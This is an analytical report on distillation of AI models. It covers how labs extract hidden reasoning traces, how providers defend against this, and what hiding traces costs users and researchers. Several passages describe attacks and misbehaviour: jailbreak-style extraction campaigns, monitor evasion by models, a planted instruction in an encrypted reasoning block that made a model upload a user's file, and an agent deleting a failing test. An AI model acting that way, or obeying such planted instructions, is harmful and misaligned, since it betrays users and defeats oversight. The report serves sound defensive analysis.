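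In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that some Chinese laboratories get around the limits of American companies' interfaces to collect reasoning, and he thinks the companies should be able to prevent it. He objects to the term "distillation attacks" because it could discredit distillation, which is a standard method. He would call the conduct jailbreaking or abuse.

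Lambert also notes that companies rarely enforced their bans on training competitors until recently, and that American developers break them too. Elon Musk answered "Partly" when asked in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. Lambert has a stake in this question because he helps build the Olmo models, which were trained partly on the output of closed models. He disputes how companies describe the campaigns and what governments should do about them, but not that the campaigns took place.

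### How providers measure their defences

OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on how well their defences work. OpenAI counted how often attacks succeeded in its own tests, and Anthropic estimated how much distillers collected from its live service.

| Company | What it measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Success in extracting reasoning from earlier requests | 54.0% | 0.2% |
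| OpenAI | Success in extracting reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |
| Anthropic | Reasoning tokens that distillers extracted, with the earlier amount set to 100 | 100 | 1 to 10 |

The first row compares GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with GPT-6.2 Astra. 日本時事新聞 reports that the figures are averages over OpenAI's internal tests. The second row comes from DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), a short news item that is less reliable because a language model wrote it. DoNews reports that OpenAI used six models as attackers.

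The two rows for OpenAI reflect partly different defences. Binding makes it harder to reuse old blocks, so it should mainly affect the first row. The second row covers reasoning from the current request, which has not yet left the server, so the improvement there would have to come from filters and from training the model to refuse. If DoNews reported the numbers correctly, success fell by a factor of 270 in the first row and 25 in the second. OpenAI has not said how much each defence contributed.

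The 54.0% also shows that OpenAI's response to the July campaign did little to protect its next model. OpenAI had disrupted the campaign by 28 July, largely by acting against the accounts involved, but more than half of its own test attacks worked on the model it released in September. It is unclear whether those tests were run with the fix that stopped users from moving blocks between conversations.

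A distiller can try again after a failure, so the success rate alone doesn't determine how much reasoning they could collect. If attempts succeeded independently at 0.2%, a campaign of 16,000 prompts would yield about 32 traces, compared with 8,640 at 54.0%. But real attempts aren't independent. An average of 0.2% could mean that every attack almost always fails, or that one rare attack still works well and a distiller who found it would use it every time.

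OpenAI chose the attacks, ran them and judged the results. It can test its own systems more thoroughly than outsiders can, but only with methods it knows about, and the people behind a campaign will look for others.

Anthropic cites "early evidence" that its new methods have cut the data harvested by distillers by 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, specifies that Anthropic measures this by the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract. This measure is more relevant to training a student model than a laboratory success rate because it reflects what real distillers obtained.

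But Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. If distillers switched to methods that its systems miss, the measured amount would fall even if the real amount did not. The company also seems unsure how large the effect is, since its range allows the remaining extraction to be anywhere from 1% to 10% of the earlier amount.

The figure also reflects the combined effect of several measures. Besides restricting its blocks and adding the classifier, Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack, and tightened the usage limits of accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning. Since 24 September it has again charged for requests that its more accurate safeguards block, so distillers now pay for those failed attempts. Any of these measures could have caused much of the drop.

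Anthropic says in the summary of its post that it has reduced "the rate of distillation" by more than 90%, but a count of reasoning tokens doesn't support such a broad claim. A distiller who can no longer extract traces may still train on answers, as MiniMax could with code, or have another model reconstruct the reasoning. Anthropic also warns that attackers could move to less protected models from other companies, which would add to the reported reduction even if the distiller lost nothing.

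### What the campaigns suggest about the value of traces

The July operators could have collected answers and summaries from OpenAI openly, but they used thousands of accounts to get the hidden reasoning as well. Moonshot's later interest in Claude's traces suggests the same preference. These choices are good evidence that some distillers expect traces to be useful.

The reports are weaker evidence of how useful hidden reasoning is, because trying to extract it was cheap. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov paid about 1.7 cents per query for GPT-5.4 mini, or about $280 for 16,000 queries. Even at a hundred times that price, the total would be $28,000, which a company that trains large models would pay for a modest improvement. Most of the traffic that Anthropic reported in February came from MiniMax, whose main targets didn't require hidden reasoning.

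The July campaign used only 16,000 prompts, but even a few thousand successful extractions could make a useful training set. Zhang and colleagues trained their student models on only 10,000 examples, and s1, a strong reasoning model, was trained on 1,000 carefully chosen traces. OpenAI has not said how many of the 16,000 prompts succeeded.

许 reports that Anthropic tested the value of its own traces more directly, by training one student model on Claude Opus 4.8's full traces and another on summaries. The student trained on full traces scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, while the one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. This 8.6-point gap is similar in size to the gaps in OpenAI's cybersecurity experiment, and it supports Anthropic's view that distillers gain from getting the full text. But like OpenAI's reported comparison, the test didn't include a student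 trained on reconstructed traces.

That missing comparison matters because the results of Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues suggest that extraction may mostly save distillers work. If this holds for the skills distillers want most, blocking extraction would give them some extra work but reduce their models' capability only a little. OpenAI's and Anthropic's results do not rule out a larger loss of capability on long programming and security tasks.

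No public account measures how much a campaign improved a finished model. The American agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3, but this doesn't show how well the model would have performed without that data. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert argues that the benefits vary widely between capabilities, and points to skills for which a laboratory has no complete training process of its own. By that reasoning, the same stolen trace could help one company a lot and another very little.

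## How many more queries a distiller needs

Most of the experiments described so far train students on the same number of replies and measure how many points a student loses when its developer sees less of the teacher's output. To estimate how many extra queries would make up for that loss, we also need to know how quickly students improve with more data.

### Reading the ratio off two curves

The query ratio is the number of queries a student needs to reach a target score when trained on restricted output, divided by the number it needs when trained on full output. Both numbers come from curves of student score against number of queries, one for each kind of output.

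A query ratio is only meaningful together with its target score, because the ratio can change with the target. Suppose a student trained on full traces reaches 50% on some test after 20,000 queries, and one trained on summaries needs 60,000. The query ratio at 50% is 3. To reach 60%, the two students might need 100,000 and 1 million queries, a ratio of 10.

Sometimes a student trained on restricted outputs never reaches the target score, however much data it gets. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) removed the self-reflection from 12,000 reasoning traces, which cut their average length from 11,593 tokens to 328. The student scored 34.0% on the 2024 AIME after training on the full traces and 5.0% after training on the shortened ones, compared with 15.0% before training. More shortened traces would probably not have brought it to 34%, so the query ratio at that score may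 be infinite. Real summaries could do better, because GPT-5.4 mini's are nearly twice as long as these shortened traces and a summary written by a model is more coherent than a trace with parts removed.

A distiller who reconstructs the hidden reasoning traces sends the same queries as one who can read them. If training on the reconstructions works as well as training on the originals, the distiller needs no extra queries, and hiding the traces only adds the computing needed to reconstruct them.

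A distiller may also find that an open model's traces are just as good. They would then send the closed model no queries whether or not it hides its reasoning, so the ratio is undefined.

### How fast students improve with more traces

Guha and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on OpenThoughts3, a public set of 1.2 million questions and replies with full traces from the open model QwQ-32B. They also trained it on smaller samples of the set:

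| Test | 12,000 examples | 100,000 examples | 1.2 million examples | Points gained per tenfold increase, lower then upper range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 34.0% | 54.3% | 69.0% | 22, then 14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.7% | 43.7% | 64.5% | 3, then 19 |
| GPQA Diamond | 45.6% | 51.0% | 53.7% | 6, then 3 |
| MATH500 | 84.0% | 89.0% | 90.0% | 5, then 1 |

The last column is calculated from the scores. Each example counts as one query, although the set contains up to 16 replies to the same question. Guha and colleagues found that more replies to the same question worked about as well as new questions, so a distiller doesn't need a million different questions.

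The curves are noisy. The 2024 AIME has only 30 questions, and the researchers couldn't fully explain the dips and jumps by repeating the training and testing.

Other studies found slower growth. In *NaturalThoughts*, Li, Emad and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on traces from DeepSeek-R1 for questions in many subjects. The trained model scored 37.1% on GPQA Diamond with 1,000 examples, 37.6% with 10,000, 42.5% with 100,000 and 48.3% with 500,000. A 70-billion-parameter student gained only about 2 points for each tenfold increase in examples, but it started much higher, at 63.5% with 1,000.

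The choice of questions can matter as much as the number. In *NaturalThoughts*, the smaller student scored 45.2% after training on 100,000 questions chosen because R1 and a weaker model disagreed on them. Reaching that score with random questions would have taken about 210,000. The advantage disappeared at 500,000 questions. *Beyond Scaling Law* (2025) also tries to get strong reasoning from fewer examples, partly through careful choice of teacher. A distiller using such methods could make up for a query ratio of about two without sending more queries.

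### From lost points to extra queries

If a student's score rises by a steady number of points for each tenfold increase in queries, a gap between two students converts into a ratio:

query ratio = 10^(gap in points / points gained per tenfold increase)

For example, the student in the table reached 54.3% on the 2024 AIME with 100,000 examples and then gained 13.6 points per tenfold increase. If a restriction lowered its score by 8 points at every dataset size, the student would need 10^(8 / 13.6) = 3.9 times as many examples, or about 390,000, to get back to 54.3%.

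The estimates below use a rate of 20 points per tenfold increase for a steep curve and 5 points for a flat one. Most rates in the table above fall between or near these two. The gaps come from experiments in the earlier sections, except the one in the row on answers alone.

| What the distiller trains on | Gap in points | Ratio on a steep curve | Ratio on a flat curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written solutions without log-probabilities | 2.7 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
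| Traces reconstructed from answers and summaries | 0.4 to 7.4 | 1.0 to 2.3 | 1.2 to 30 |
| Summaries instead of traces | 7.8 to 9.8 | 2.5 to 3.1 | 36 to 91 |
| Answers alone | 14.0 to 21.3 | 5 to 12 | 630 to 18,000 |

These figures assume that the restricted curve runs parallel to the full one and keeps rising until it reaches the target. They also assume that growth rates measured on mathematics, science and short programming problems hold for other tasks, including the cybersecurity work behind OpenAI's figures. The students in the growth measurements had 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may improve at a different rate. The calculation also assumes that each query gives one training example and that the restriction caused the whole gap.

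The estimate for log-probabilities uses the gain that Nie and colleagues got from adding logits to written solutions. The logits may not account for all of that gain, so a reasonable range for the ratio is 1 to 3.5. The ratio is 1 for a distiller who could not have used the log-probabilities anyway, for example because the teacher and student models split text into different tokens. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) gives this mismatch as one reason distillers of reasoning usually train on text.

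The ratio could be higher if an interface scored the student's own text. In Thinking Machines' experiment, the teacher graded about a fifth as many solutions as it would have had to write, a ratio of about 5. OpenAI's documented interface doesn't directly score submitted text, so removing its log-probabilities would take away little of this advantage. A distiller could also use the teacher's written criteria instead of log-probabilities, as in Hong and colleagues' experiment.

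A distiller who trains directly on summaries would need 2.5 to 91 times as many queries, and possibly no number would be enough. The range is wide mostly because nobody has published the growth rate for long security tasks. The range for reconstructed traces starts at 1 and could go lower, since some students in the earlier experiments learned more from reconstructions than from real traces.

The gaps for answers alone come from *Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025), which used one teacher, Qwen3-235B-A22B, to answer the same questions with reasoning switched on and with it off. After training on 1.3 million general examples, students with 7 billion parameters scored 66.3% on open-ended mathematics problems with traces and 45.0% without them. After 300,000 mathematics examples, the scores were 73.6% and 59.6%. The comparison probably exaggerates how much hiding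 traces hurts distillation, because this teacher answered without reasoning, while a closed model still reasons before it writes its visible answer.

### Which experiments vary the number of queries

To measure the ratio, researchers would have to vary the number of queries under both kinds of access, with the same teacher, student and questions. None of the training experiments on language models described here does this in full:

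| Experiment | Full output | Restricted output |
|---|---|---|
| Guha and colleagues | Many sizes, up to 1.2 million | Shortened traces at 12,000 |
| Li and colleagues (NaturalThoughts) | 1,000 to 500,000 | Answers alone at one size |
| Boizard and colleagues | 300,000 and 1.3 million, with different questions | The same two sets |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10,000, with R1 as teacher | Reconstructed traces at 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000, with GPT-5.4 mini as teacher |
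| Nie and colleagues | One size | One size |
| OpenAI's test of summaries and traces | One reported comparison | One reported comparison |

The NaturalThoughts experiments come closest to measuring how many more queries a distiller needs without traces. A student trained only on R1's final answers scored 34.0% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 37.6% for one trained on full traces. Both students apparently trained on 10,000 examples, since 37.6% is also the score in the 10,000-example run. With traces, 1,000 examples were enough to score 37.1%, so a distiller without traces needed more than 10 times as many examples to reach 34.0%.

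The formula would have given a lower ratio of 5.4, based on a gap of 3.6 points and the 4.9 points that the student gained between 10,000 and 100,000 examples. The two methods disagree because the student gained 8 points from its first 1,000 traces and almost nothing from the next 9,000, so the two curves can't be parallel. Estimates based on a single gap could easily be several times too high or too low.

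Part of the gap also comes from how long the students reason. The student trained on answers generated about 320 tokens per question, and the one trained on traces generated about 8,700. Reinforcement learning might teach the student trained on answers to reason for longer, which would lower the ratio.

*CoT Information* (2025) used a simulation to measure how many more examples a learner needs when it sees only final outputs than when it sees every step. The researchers varied the number of examples, ran each test 500 times and recorded when the average error first fell to a given level. Seeing the steps reduced the number of examples needed by a factor of 100 to 1,000, in line with the paper's theoretical prediction of about 600. The learners chose from a fixed set of simple rules, so the result shows that the reduction can be large but not how large it is for language models.

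In theory, there is also an upper limit on how many more examples a distiller needs when the traces are hidden. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* proves that, in a model where traces have *M* binary steps and the allowed error is ε, a learner without traces needs at most about 40 × *M* / ε times as many examples as a learner with traces that aims for an error 24 times smaller. With 100 steps and an error of 0.01, the factor is 400,000. But the learner in the proof tries every possible set of hidden traces, and with 100 steps a single example already has 2^100 possible traces, so a real distiller could run out of computing power long before it runs out of queries.

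### Traces from open models

For ordinary mathematics and science, a distiller can often avoid these extra queries by using an open model. OpenThoughts3 already contains 1.2 million replies with reasoning traces, and anyone who needs others can run an open model on their own questions without a query cap.

An open teacher doesn't have to be the strongest model available. QwQ-32B averaged slightly lower than DeepSeek-R1 across 12 tests (64.2% against 65.3%), but students trained on its replies averaged 1.9 points higher with programming questions and 2.6 points higher with mathematics questions.

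Guha and colleagues also compared traces from R1, an open model, with traces from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model whose full reasoning Anthropic still showed. Claude and R1 each answered the 1,000 questions of the s1 dataset. The student trained on R1's replies scored 56.7% on the 2024 AIME and 63.6% on GPQA Diamond, while the one trained on Claude's scored 40.0% and 51.5%. When Claude replaced R1 for only the programming or only the science part of a larger dataset, most scores were slightly lower. Distillers working on these subjects would have lost little if Anthropic had hidden Claude 3.7's traces then.

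A more recent result suggests that a newer open teacher may not help small students much either. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) describes students trained on examples from open DeepSeek models. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 71.8% to 79.7% as the training set grew from 16,500 to 88,900 examples, but the last two increases added only 0.3 and 0.4 points. For another student, replacing DeepSeek-V3.2 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the teacher raised the score from 80.6% to 81.0%. Small students may have little left to gain on these tests from more traces of any kind.

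A distiller can also combine open traces with a closed model's answers. Zhang and colleagues added R1's traces to those they had reconstructed from GPT-5.4 mini, which raised Llama's JEEBench score from 15.5% to 19.9% without further queries. Boizard and colleagues found that students could get most of the benefit of traces on open-ended mathematics when only 25% of their examples included them. The traces and answers in Boizard's study came from the same teacher, so mixing two teachers might work less well.

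### What the extra queries cost

The replies that Zhang and colleagues collected from GPT-5.4 mini cost about 1.7 cents each, at $4.50 per million output tokens. A long agent task that used 500,000 output tokens would cost $2.25 at the same price, not counting the text the agent has to read.

The table's baseline is a distiller who needs 100,000 replies when nothing is hidden. The times are based on a limit of 1,000 queries a day per account and one query per reply.

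| Query ratio | Queries | Cost for short problems | Cost for long agent tasks | Time with one account | Time with 1,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | $1,700 | $225,000 | 100 days | 2.4 hours |
| 3 | 300,000 | $5,200 | $675,000 | 300 days | 7 hours |
| 10 | 1 million | $17,000 | $2.3 million | 2.7 years | 1 day |
| 90 | 9 million | $156,000 | $20 million | 25 years | 9 days |

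For short problems, a company that trains large models could afford even a ratio of 90. If a leading model cost ten times as much per token, a ratio of 3 would still cost only $52,000. Collecting a set as large as OpenThoughts3, which RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* puts at about 10 billion tokens, would cost $45,000 at GPT-5.4 mini's price.

The daily limit would stop a distiller with one account but not an organised campaign. The roughly 24,000 accounts that Anthropic reported in February could have sent 24 million queries a day under such a limit.

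Limits on requests would slow the collection of agent tasks more, because an agent that makes 100 tool calls sends about 100 requests. At 1,000 requests a day, one account could finish only 10 tasks. A thousand accounts would need 10 days to collect 100,000 tasks, and 100 days if the distiller needed 10 times as many. A campaign that lasts for months gives the provider more time to detect and ban the accounts.

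Besides making queries, a distiller has to train on the replies, which takes longer when they include traces. In Boizard and colleagues' experiments, replies with traces were 5 to 20 times as long as those without. For the same training computation, a larger student trained on answers usually did at least as well as a smaller one trained on traces. On open-ended mathematics, a student with 7 billion parameters trained on answers roughly matched one with 1.5 billion trained on traces, and the smaller student took 1.6 times as much computation to train. A distiller without traces could therefore recover some of the loss by training a larger model. The advantage of training a larger model on answers shrank as the students grew, and it disappeared for open-ended tasks at 7 billion parameters and above.

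### When hiding traces matters most

Hiding traces protects a developer most when its model is well ahead of every open model and the tasks are long, because traces from open models and reconstructed traces are then both poor substitutes. OpenAI and Anthropic found gaps of 8 to 10 points between full traces and summaries in cybersecurity and software engineering, where tasks are often long.

Long traces also seem especially useful for training. When Guha and colleagues removed every trace longer than 8,192 tokens from their set of 12,000, the student's average score fell from 51.4% to 42.3%, though some of that loss came from having fewer examples. Long traces would also be the hardest for a distiller to rebuild from a short answer.

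The Frontier Model Forum says distillers want to copy how a model completes a whole task, and it lists programming and tool use by agents among their main targets. Distillers can see the tool calls and their results even when the reasoning is hidden, so hiding it gives only partial protection there too.

Hiding traces matters least for school and contest mathematics, where open traces are plentiful. It also does little against a distiller training a very small student model. In Boizard and colleagues' experiments, student models with 0.5 billion parameters scored 14.5% on open-ended mathematics after training on mathematics answers, but 9.2% after training on traces.

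### Can checkable answers replace traces?

If a program can check the answers to a task, a developer with enough computing power may be able to use reinforcement learning instead of anyone else's traces. Microsoft AI (2026) trained MAI-Thinking-1, which has 1 trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them for each token, without distilling other companies' models. It scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering.

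Smaller models still do better when trained on traces than with reinforcement learning alone. Boizard and colleagues cite DeepSeek's finding that a model distilled from R1 averaged 71.6% across several tests, compared with 58.5% for its counterpart trained only with reinforcement learning. Mistral found a much smaller difference for a model with 24 billion parameters, 60.7% against 58.9%.

Reinforcement learning also takes more computation. Maginative's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* gives 17,920 GPU hours for reinforcement learning and 1,800 for on-policy distillation in one mathematics comparison. Thinking Machines attributes much of the inefficiency to sparse feedback, which doesn't identify the faulty step when a student model gets a problem wrong. A trace, by contrast, shows the student every step of a solution.

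Checking answers added little when students already had traces. Guha and colleagues tried several ways to remove replies likely to be wrong, and none clearly beat keeping every reply. In an earlier version of their dataset, checking lowered a 7-billion-parameter student's average score from 45.0% to 41.9% but raised a 32-billion-parameter student's from 62.1% to 64.5%. In the NaturalThoughts experiments, choosing questions with short, easily checked answers helped only in mathematics. A trace that ends in a wrong answer can apparently still teach useful habits, which a student can't learn from a check of the answer alone.

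Checkable answers only partly replace traces, and the distiller has to make up the difference with more computation rather than more queries. Long agent tasks require the most extra computation. If an attempt takes 500,000 tokens and ends in a single pass or fail, a student model that rarely succeeds has to generate a lot of text for each useful reward. Training first on even a modest number of good traces could avoid much of that computation.

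## What the restrictions cost users and researchers

Hiding reasoning and log-probabilities makes distillation harder, but it also takes these outputs away from ordinary customers and outside researchers. Most of the evidence on how this loss affects them is about reasoning.

### Gemini's raw thoughts

In May 2025 Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro's raw thoughts with summaries in AI Studio, its web tool for developers. The first complaint in *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, drew 107 likes. Its author had used the thoughts to debug prompts and to see how the model reached a result.

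Other users described more specific losses. One cancelled a subscription because they could no longer check that the model was following a long set of custom instructions. Another had relied on the thoughts to catch misunderstandings early, and now used more tokens repeatedly trying to correct them. Two users valued being able to read in the thoughts that they were wrong, because the model's polite answers would avoid the subject. These posts show what some people used the thoughts for, but not how many customers needed them.

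Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google, replied in the thread that the value of raw thoughts "is clear". He said Google had removed them from its API months earlier but had kept them in AI Studio because developers needed them. He added that very few people read the thoughts in the consumer app. He said Google could "explore" restoring them in AI Studio, and that he could imagine them becoming a critical requirement as models did more of their work while reasoning. In another reply, Google acknowledged that the summaries lacked the depth needed for debugging.

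These replies don't mention distillation, although one user guessed that it was the real reason for the change.

The loss may be greater for agents, which can do damage before anyone reads their answer. Suppose an agent has to fix a failing test and decides in its reasoning to delete it instead. A customer who can read the reasoning may stop the agent in time, but one who sees only its tool calls finds out when it deletes the file. O'Shei, an engineer, argues that reasoning, though not always reliable, often gives the first sign that an agent is going wrong, but gives no figures for how many failures customers catch this way.

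Raw traces are also hard to read. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) reports a user study in which participants looking for errors found the traces too long, repetitive and poorly organised. Several couldn't connect a conclusion to its premises after the model had corrected itself or changed direction. Some searched the web to check the steps instead. Subbarao Kambhampati, a professor of AI at Arizona State University, told VentureBeat that most users can't make sense of raw traces, and that DeepSeek-R1 writes 30 pages to solve a simple planning problem. He expects summaries to be easier to follow but questions how well they reflect what the model did.

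### When a summary differs from the trace

A summary can mislead readers by leaving things out. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (2025) describes a test in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the 24 game, where the player combines given numbers to make 24. The model tried many combinations in its trace but listed only a few when asked to summarise all its attempts. Someone who read only that list would think the search had been much narrower.

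Claude 3.7 Sonnet was summarising its own work there. Anthropic now uses a separate model for summaries, which may do better. Summaries by a provider's own system can still contain errors. For example, GPT-5.4 mini's summary of the vector problem garbled the expression to be computed.

Outsiders can't easily measure how often this happens, because they would need the hidden traces to compare with the summaries. They also can't assume that a change in the summaries reflects a change in the model's reasoning, since Anthropic warns that it may change the instructions it gives the summarizer.

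### Research on monitoring

Safety researchers want to know whether a trace shows how a model reached its answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tested this on nine open models and seven sets of reasoning problems. It used each model's internal state to estimate when the model had settled on an answer, then compared that with when the answer appeared in the trace.

The written trace often differed from how the model reached its answer. Most commonly, the model had already settled on an answer but kept writing as if it were still working it out. In a divisor problem, for example, a model might settle on 21 as soon as it finds that 147 is 7 × 21, and the check that follows might have no effect on the answer. The researchers conclude that a trace is useful but imperfect for oversight.

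All nine models were fairly small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The method needs access to a model's internal state as well as its traces, so publishing the traces of closed models would not have been enough to include them. Hiding traces also prevents tests that need only the text, such as checking whether a trace states that the model used a hint in the prompt.

For closed models, the public therefore depends largely on what developers report. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that models of this class could evade its reasoning monitors under adversarial conditions, mainly when testers instructed them to. It found no sign that the models were hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, and thought the risk might be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. The account is more credible because it reflects badly on OpenAI's own model, but outsiders can't check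 it against the reasoning traces.

A few outsiders have studied closed models' reasoning by extracting it. Panfilov and colleagues found that some GPT-5 reasoning was clipped, ungrammatical and hard to follow, and that such text seemed more common in OpenAI's models than in Claude or Gemini. Legibility matters for safety because monitors work best on text they can read. The attacks stopped working after the researchers disclosed them to the companies, so better protection against distillation also makes such findings harder to repeat.

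### Paying for tokens nobody can count

Customers pay for hidden reasoning by the token and have to trust the provider's count. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) shows one request for which the interface reported 2,624 reasoning tokens, which would cost about 1.2 cents at GPT-5.4 mini's price. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) warns that a provider could report more tokens than its model generated, and argues that customers need a way to audit the count without seeing the trace.

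*CoIn* (2025) proposes such an audit. The provider divides the trace into blocks of 256 tokens and gives the auditor a fingerprint of each, so that the provider can't change a block later. The auditor then samples blocks and checks that their content is related to the answer. In the original tests, the audit detected inflated counts up to 94.7% of the time.

The provider still chooses which blocks to submit. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that the provider could repeat the whole honest trace several times without detection, because each copy is as relevant to the answer as the original. This inflated the token count by 1,469% on average, which would turn a $100 bill into one of $1,569. Rejecting identical blocks helped only partly, because the provider could still inflate the count by 687% by adding a few tokens to each copy so that the copies differed.

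*Predictive Auditing* estimates the length of the hidden trace from the question and the answer, then flags bills that are much higher than the estimate. But the provider controls the answer, and Hoque and colleagues found that rewriting it to be longer raised the estimate by 30% on average. The provider also supplies the examples the auditor learns from, and could inflate its count by up to 247% by manipulating them.

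Even publishing the full trace would not be enough for users to verify their bills, because the same text can be split into different numbers of tokens. For example, "moon" might be one token or two ("mo" and "on"). By reporting too many tokens for some replies and too few for others, a provider could overcharge by 50.85% in total and still pass a statistical audit. Hoque and colleagues recommend evidence that the provider doesn't control, such as secure hardware that records the computation or a third party that repeats it.

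These experiments show that providers could cheat, but they are not evidence that any do. Panfilov and colleagues found that recovered reasoning closely matched reported token counts, which would be unlikely if providers had greatly inflated the counts.

### What log-probabilities are for

Log-probabilities have common uses besides distillation, such as measuring a model's confidence in its answer. Suppose a company asks a model to label each incoming email "refund" or "complaint". The model labels two emails "refund", the first with a probability of 0.98 and the second with 0.55. If the company can see the log-probabilities (−0.02 and −0.60), it can accept the first label and send the second email to a person. It can't make that distinction from the text alone, because the two replies are identical.

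The company could repeat each request and count the labels. Estimating the 0.55 probability with a typical error of 0.05 takes about 100 requests. A rougher check takes only ten requests, which would all return "refund" with a probability of 82% for the first email and 0.3% for the second. The company could also ask the model to state its confidence in words, but it would first have to check those statements against known results.

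Researchers use log-probabilities to score multiple-choice tests. Suppose a model gives the options A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.41, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.09, and the correct answer is B. A later version gives A 0.40 and B 0.39. Both versions would answer "A" if they always picked the most likely option, so a score based only on the text would show no improvement.

Scores based on generated text also combine a model's knowledge with its ability to follow a format. For example, Shen and colleagues' untrained student hardly ever gave a usable answer to multiple-choice science questions. Comparing the log-probabilities of the options would have produced an answer to every question.

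The third use is detecting unannounced changes to a model. If an update lowered the probability of "mat" in the cat prompt from 0.641 to 0.62, its log-probability would fall from −0.44 to −0.48. A customer could see that in a few requests if the interface returned stable values. A customer who could only count how often "mat" appeared would need about 8,300 replies before the change and as many after it to have an 80% chance of noticing. Checking many prompts would reduce the number of replies needed for each, but counting words would still be far less efficient than reading log-probabilities.

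Log-probabilities are less informative about a reasoning model's confidence than about other models'. Once the trace for the divisor problem ends with "So 21", the model gives "21" a probability close to 1 in the answer, even if it made a mistake earlier. Repeating the request produces a new trace, which may reach a different result, so it can be a better test of confidence than the answer's log-probabilities. Customers therefore lose less when a provider withholds log-probabilities for a reasoning model.

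### Secrets in encrypted blocks

Developers often publish logs of their agent sessions so that others can study or continue the work. These logs can contain encrypted reasoning blocks, which the developers can't read. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 such sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face and recovered the text of 315,320 blocks.

They found 182 credentials and 367 pieces of personal information. Only 0.3% of the blocks contained anything private, but 4.9% of the sessions had at least one. Much of the personal information was invented for benchmarks that give an agent a fictional customer to serve. Sessions by real users still contained 62 API keys (codes that give access to a paid service), 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 7 private keys.

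Some of these leaks happened because users were trying to be careful. When a user asks an agent to remove private details from a project, the agent may list those details in its reasoning to keep track of them. If it does, the user then publishes the cleaned project along with a hidden list of the details that were removed. In real users' sessions, 64 of the 704 private items that the researchers recovered from reasoning appeared nowhere in the visible conversation.

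The owner of a readable trace could have searched it for the same secrets and deleted them. With encrypted blocks, the only safe option is to delete the blocks entirely, which leaves anyone who continues the session without the earlier reasoning.

Blocks from strangers can also carry hidden instructions. In one of Panfilov and colleagues' tests, a user asked only for help adding a slide to a presentation, but the model had received such a block and wrote a script that uploaded the presentation to an outside server. Nothing in the visible conversation revealed the instruction.

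On some models, Anthropic ties blocks to the account that created them, and it cites the risk from shared transcripts as one reason. Unlike most of the other restrictions, this one therefore protects customers as well as Anthropic.

### Broken integrations and blocked requests

Tying each reasoning block to its conversation causes problems for programs that edit earlier messages. According to Anthropic, these include programs that shorten old tool results, add or remove tools, insert temporary reminders, or summarise old messages to save space. Even putting today's date in the standing instructions can cause an error, because if the program updates the date when a conversation continues past midnight, it changes the text before every earlier block.

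Developers can have the interface drop the affected blocks instead of returning an error, but Anthropic warns that this can significantly increase the number of output tokens the customer pays for. It recommends its own features for summarising conversations and changing tools partway through. Leaving earlier messages unchanged also makes requests faster and cheaper, because the interface can reuse work it has already done on them.

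Because Anthropic exempts older accounts by default on several models, a developer with an older account could release a tool that works in testing but fails for customers with newer accounts.

Anthropic's filter against reasoning extraction can also block ordinary prompts. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists common triggers, including a scratchpad that the model fills in before answering and a field named "reasoning" in structured output. Developers have long used both to improve answers or to record how a program made a decision. They can still ask the model for a short explanation, the evidence for a result or a list of the actions taken.

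Anthropic charges for these blocked requests even if the model produces no output, so a customer may pay for a long prompt and get an empty reply. It charges only for categories where it has measured few mistakes, so it does not charge when its cybersecurity filter blocks a request before any output. 许 reports that Anthropic acknowledges the effect on legitimate customers who trigger the filter by accident.

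Wrongly blocked requests are rare by Anthropic's count, but they are unlikely to be spread evenly across customers. A company whose template includes a "reasoning" field might have every request blocked until it finds the cause, while most others never see a refusal. Anthropic's filter against developing competing models can also block harmless work by machine-learning researchers, who may still be charged for the blocked requests.

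### Why developers don't simply publish the traces

Traces can contain harmful information even when the answer doesn't. Panfilov and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to think about why some cars are easy to steal, but to answer only with advice for manufacturers. The answer recommended better locks and other protections, while the hidden reasoning described how thieves exploit particular weaknesses. Much of this was already public, and one example can't show how often traces contain something more dangerous. But the example does show that a filter applied only to answers would miss such material.

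Training the model to keep its reasoning harmless as well could undermine the monitoring OpenAI wanted to protect, because the model might learn to leave evidence of misbehavior out of the trace without changing what it does. But the risk of harmful text is a weaker reason to withhold traces that haven't been trained this way from researchers who understand what they may contain.

Privacy is a stronger reason to hide the chain of thought. A model that remembers earlier conversations may bring up personal details in its reasoning that the user never mentioned in the current one. If the customer is a company running a service for the public, showing it the full trace could reveal its users' personal information.

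### Options between showing and hiding

Providers could return some of these outputs to some people. The estimates of what a distiller would gain come from the experiments in earlier sections, not from tests of these policies:

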